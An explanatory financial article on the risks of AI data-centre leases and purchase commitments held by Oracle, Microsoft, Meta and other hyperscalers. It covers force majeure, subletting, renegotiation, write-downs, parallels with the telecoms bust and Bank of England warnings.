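When a building is finished late, the tenant's rent normally starts late too, but Oracle may have to pay on time for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus it is leasing to serve OpenAI. In September, Oracle sent the developer, a unit of Blue Owl, a force majeure notice over delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Such a notice invokes a contract term that can excuse a party from obligations it can't meet because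 of events outside its control. Oracle wants protection from rent if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening, but says it is not leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

The notice may not help much. Mark (2026) writes in *$ORCL's New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms*, a blog summary of a Wall Street Journal report, that Oracle cannot terminate the lease and owes rent even if the site has no power. Oracle is also responsible for finding the power, and state regulators have repeatedly rejected a 17-mile gas pipeline that the campus needs for its fuel cells. If the summary is right, Oracle bears nearly all the cost of a delay, and Blue Owl and its lenders are safe as long as Oracle can pay.

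### Using the capacity or subletting it

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have large businesses that could use spare servers, but they would give up the income from renting those servers out. A gigawatt of computing power that would rent for $10 billion to $13 billion a year might earn much less running a company's own experiments.

A company can reduce that loss by moving work from rented servers to its own. Microsoft declined to renew a contract for AI capacity it rented from Oracle and has been switching that capacity off, according to *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* (Coglianese, 2026). Microsoft had rented the servers for its Bing search engine in 2023, when AI chips were very scarce, but their older generation of Nvidia chips no longer suited its needs.

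If customers let their contracts expire in a slump, the firm that owns the servers would bear the loss. Oracle does not seem to have that problem yet. It said in September that customers had renewed contracts for some chips that were about four years old, at prices 20% above the original contract, according to DoNews' *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's story. Microsoft also has more than $80 billion of commitments to smaller cloud firms, including CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius. Those firms would have to find new customers if Microsoft did not renew.

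Subletting works best when other companies need space. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data centre leases and dropped projects with about two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe. The landlords quickly re-let some of the capacity to Google and Meta. Microsoft's cost of leaving was low because it had not yet signed final leases for much of the capacity.

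Microsoft later ran short of capacity, although many people had read these exits as a sign of falling demand for AI. Much of the capacity it rented after the exits came from smaller cloud firms, and by the autumn of 2026 some of its managers were unhappy with those firms' high prices and late deliveries. Giving up buildings in 2025 probably saved Microsoft some rent but left it more dependent on expensive suppliers.

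Subletting would recover less with fewer willing tenants. Suppose the five companies did not need a fifth of the buildings covered by their $1.3 trillion of unstarted leases and could sublet them for only half the rent. They would lose $130 billion over the life of the leases, or $6.5 billion to $8.7 billion a year if the leases averaged 15 to 20 years. If they found no tenants, the total loss would double to $260 billion.

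Some sites struggle to attract tenants even now. The developer Crusoe paused a planned data centre in Wyoming after failing to win customers, including Google, according to *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (Collins, 2026). A hyperscaler trying to sublet a remote building could face the same problem.

### Renegotiating

Most of the commitments are contracts, but Axios notes that the two sides could in theory renegotiate them. The result would depend on the deal. No two contracts for building AI data centres look quite alike, according to The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power*.

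A large customer has an advantage because its supplier wants future business. In October 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of a deal to lease computing capacity from Nscale, a British start-up, at a planned site in Loughton, near London. Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale that the site would have no power until the 2030s. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), Nscale called its relationship with Microsoft "strong and long-term".

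Nscale had good reason to stay polite, since Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its contracts, according to Kommersant's *The Telegraph* (2026), and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Weeks later, Microsoft turned down an option to more than double a separate deal with Nscale in Texas, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). The expansion could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, but Microsoft had never promised to take it, so Nscale lost expected growth rather than money it was owed.

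Renegotiation is harder when the supplier has borrowed against the contract. Morgan Stanley's researchers point out that suppliers and developers can use hyperscalers' leases, guarantees and purchase commitments to raise loans before the hyperscalers pay anything. Suppose a developer collects $100 million a year in rent and owes its lender $80 million a year. If the tenant negotiates the rent down to $85 million, the developer loses most of its profit but can still repay the loan. At $70 million, the developer is $10 million short each year, so the lender would probably refuse the reduction unless the alternative was an empty building.

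### Paying to leave

Some contracts set the terms on which a company can leave. Meta's guarantee on its Hyperion campus, for example, protects bondholders at the expense of Meta's shareholders.

A hyperscaler that cancelled a power contract might pay a termination fee. If the fee didn't cover what the power company had spent on plants or grid connections, its owners or other customers would bear the rest. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so a hyperscaler could afford to cancel even an expensive power contract if it no longer needed the servers.

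Memory contracts could be much more expensive to exit. A customer with a take-or-pay contract may have to accept the chips and resell them at a loss. If it must buy a million memory modules at a minimum price of $600 each and the market price has fallen to $300, it loses $300 million.

Micron's contracts set minimum prices and guarantee it about $100 billion. If market prices fell to half those minimums, customers would pay about $50 billion more than the market price over the life of the contracts. Micron would lose that money only if the customers could not pay.

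### Writing the asset down

A write-down reduces profit immediately but takes no extra cash, because the company has already spent the money or will keep paying rent as before. The charge shows shareholders a loss the company has already suffered.

Meta took charges of this kind in 2022 and 2023, when it cut staff, gave up offices and redesigned its data centres to handle more AI work. Its annual reports show impairment charges of about $2.2 billion on offices in 2022 and $2.4 billion in 2023. It also wrote off $1.34 billion of data centre assets in 2022, including work on projects it had abandoned, and reversed $224 million of that the next year. The net total of about $5.7 billion was roughly 8% of Meta's operating profit for the two years.

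Meta's data centre charge was only about 4% of its 2022 capex. The same share of the $140 billion that S&P expects Meta to spend in 2026 would be about $6 billion. But Meta took the charge while it was replacing an old design and its need for computing was still growing. A company with too many finished data centres could have to write off much more, including the servers.

### Lessons from the telecoms bust

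In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Cisco sold them networking equipment. Parts were scarce, so Cisco built up its inventory and signed longer contracts for components that were slow to arrive.

Then demand collapsed, and Cisco's revenue fell about 30% from the previous quarter, to $4.7 billion in the three months to April 2001. The company took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, including parts it had promised to buy, and reported a net loss of about $2.7 billion. The charge was about 10% of its revenue for the year. For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together, 10% of a year's revenue would be about $190 billion.

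Cisco had plenty of cash and survived, but its shares did not return to their March 2000 peak until December 2025.

Many companies that had borrowed to build networks failed. Global Crossing, which ran undersea and long-distance cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. Global Crossing's old shareholders lost their entire investment, and its creditors recovered only a small part of what they had lent. WorldCom, a much larger telecoms company, went bankrupt in July 2002, although accounting fraud also contributed to its collapse.

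Today's memory contracts look a lot like Cisco's orders for parts. In both cases, a shortage led buyers to commit far ahead when it was hardest to tell lasting demand from a rush to secure supplies. Oracle, CoreWeave and the smaller data centre developers also resemble the network builders, because they depend on borrowed money and a few large customers. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported that the Bank also found US share prices reminiscent of those before the dotcom bubble burst.

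The comparison with the telecoms boom fits Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon less well. They have large profits from other businesses, and customers are using their servers, while most of the fibre laid in the boom carried no traffic when the builders failed.

Unused AI data centres would be harder to keep for later than unused fibre, though. Fibre lasts for decades, so new owners could buy the cables cheaply and wait for traffic to catch up, but about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre goes on computing hardware that may last five years. If demand took five years to recover, the building and its power connection would still be useful, but most of the original investment would be gone.

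### If a large AI customer could not pay

Oracle is the most exposed of the five companies, because OpenAI accounts for about $300 billion of its backlog. Assuming equal payments over five years, Oracle would lose $60 billion a year if OpenAI stopped paying. That is more than a quarter of the revenue Oracle expects in its 2030 financial year.

Oracle would still have to pay for its buildings and servers. The $261 billion of leases it had in March would cost between $13 billion and $17 billion a year if they averaged 15 to 20 years. Oracle could rent the servers meant for OpenAI to someone else, but probably at a lower price, since OpenAI is most likely to fail when AI revenue is disappointing everywhere.

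S&P would then have reason to cut Oracle's rating to junk, which would make new borrowing more expensive. Suppliers that had let Oracle pay later would risk not being paid. Oracle's landlords could repay their lenders as long as Oracle kept paying rent. If it stopped, the lenders would have to find new tenants for buildings full of equipment that the market didn't need.

The spare servers would also lower the prices other cloud firms can charge. CoreWeave already looks fragile. Its unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). Investors demand a return that high only when they see a serious risk of losing money.

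Some banks are trying to reduce their exposure. Faisal reports that Citi and JPMorgan have been marketing portfolios of AI-related loans and that the Spanish bank BBVA is considering passing on the risk of about €500 million of data centre loans. When a bank sells a loan, the buyer bears the loss if the borrower fails, and it becomes harder for regulators to see who bears the risk.

Microsoft could absorb OpenAI's failure more easily, even though their contracts are worth about $250 billion. Microsoft has a AAA credit rating and many other customers, and it could use some of the servers itself. Its shareholders would still suffer a large loss, because 37% of its backlog would disappear.

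### What did the Bank of England warn about?

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was concerned that growing links between lenders, developers and technology companies would help problems spread from one market to another.

The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is consistent with the October count of $3.2 trillion, which rises to almost $4 trillion with the five companies' adjusted debt, about $770 billion by Moody's figure. The Bank's total also includes guarantees and SpaceX. Both totals measure promises rather than expected losses.

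The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Investors who own no technology shares could therefore lose money through bond funds. The Bank also thinks AI borrowing may be raising interest rates worldwide, which would make loans more expensive for governments, households and other companies.

Falling share prices could spread the trouble much faster than unpaid rent. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, which is more than the whole October count, although prices later partly recovered. Hedge funds worsened some of the market moves by reducing their borrowing. The Bank warned that in a more severe fall, investors with losses on shares might also have to sell government bonds and other assets.

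The Bank found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, could reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be a noticeable slowdown but much milder than the 2008 financial crisis.

### How much could the five companies absorb?

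If a fifth of everything in the October count turned out to be useless and could not be resold, the companies would waste $380 billion on orders, or $76 billion a year if the payments were spread evenly over five years. Unneeded leases would add $13 billion to $17 billion a year once they had all started. The total, about $90 billion a year, is 14% of the $644 billion of cash that the five companies and CoreWeave generated, after dividends, in the year to June.

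As a group, the Big Tech companies could probably survive if the capacity is not needed. Long leases help because the rent falls due gradually and the companies have time to find other uses for the buildings.

A slump in AI would also reduce the cash available to meet these commitments, since cloud computing is now a large source of profit for Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Nearly a quarter of Alphabet's orders fall due within a year, so it would have little time to adjust if demand fell suddenly. An average across the companies also obscures Oracle's position, because Oracle can't use Microsoft's cash to pay its rent.

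### Would a slowdown of frontier AI cancel the contracts?

Governments could restrict the development of the most advanced AI models, or AI companies could agree to slow down. Neither would automatically release the companies from their commitments. Much would depend on the wording of each contract.

A government order that made it illegal to operate a data centre might count as force majeure. A voluntary agreement between AI companies would be a weaker excuse, because they would have chosen to use less computing. A tenant with hell-or-high-water terms would probably have to pay the rent in either case.

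Under the terms Anthropic has published, it would still owe its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it did not need the capacity. Its disclosed rights to leave the Microsoft contract do not cover a decision to stop training larger models. These terms suggest that Anthropic's shareholders would bear the cost first, and that the cloud companies would lose money only if Anthropic could no longer pay.

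The type of slowdown would matter too. If the rules limited only the training of new models, companies could use many of the same servers to run existing ones, and customers would still pay for that. Limits on how much people could use AI would leave far more equipment idle.

Bryant warned in his Bloomberg column that long commitments could hamper the companies' response to slowing demand. The commitments could also make a deliberate slowdown harder, because a company that has promised to pay for several years of chips and electricity has a strong financial reason to keep using them.
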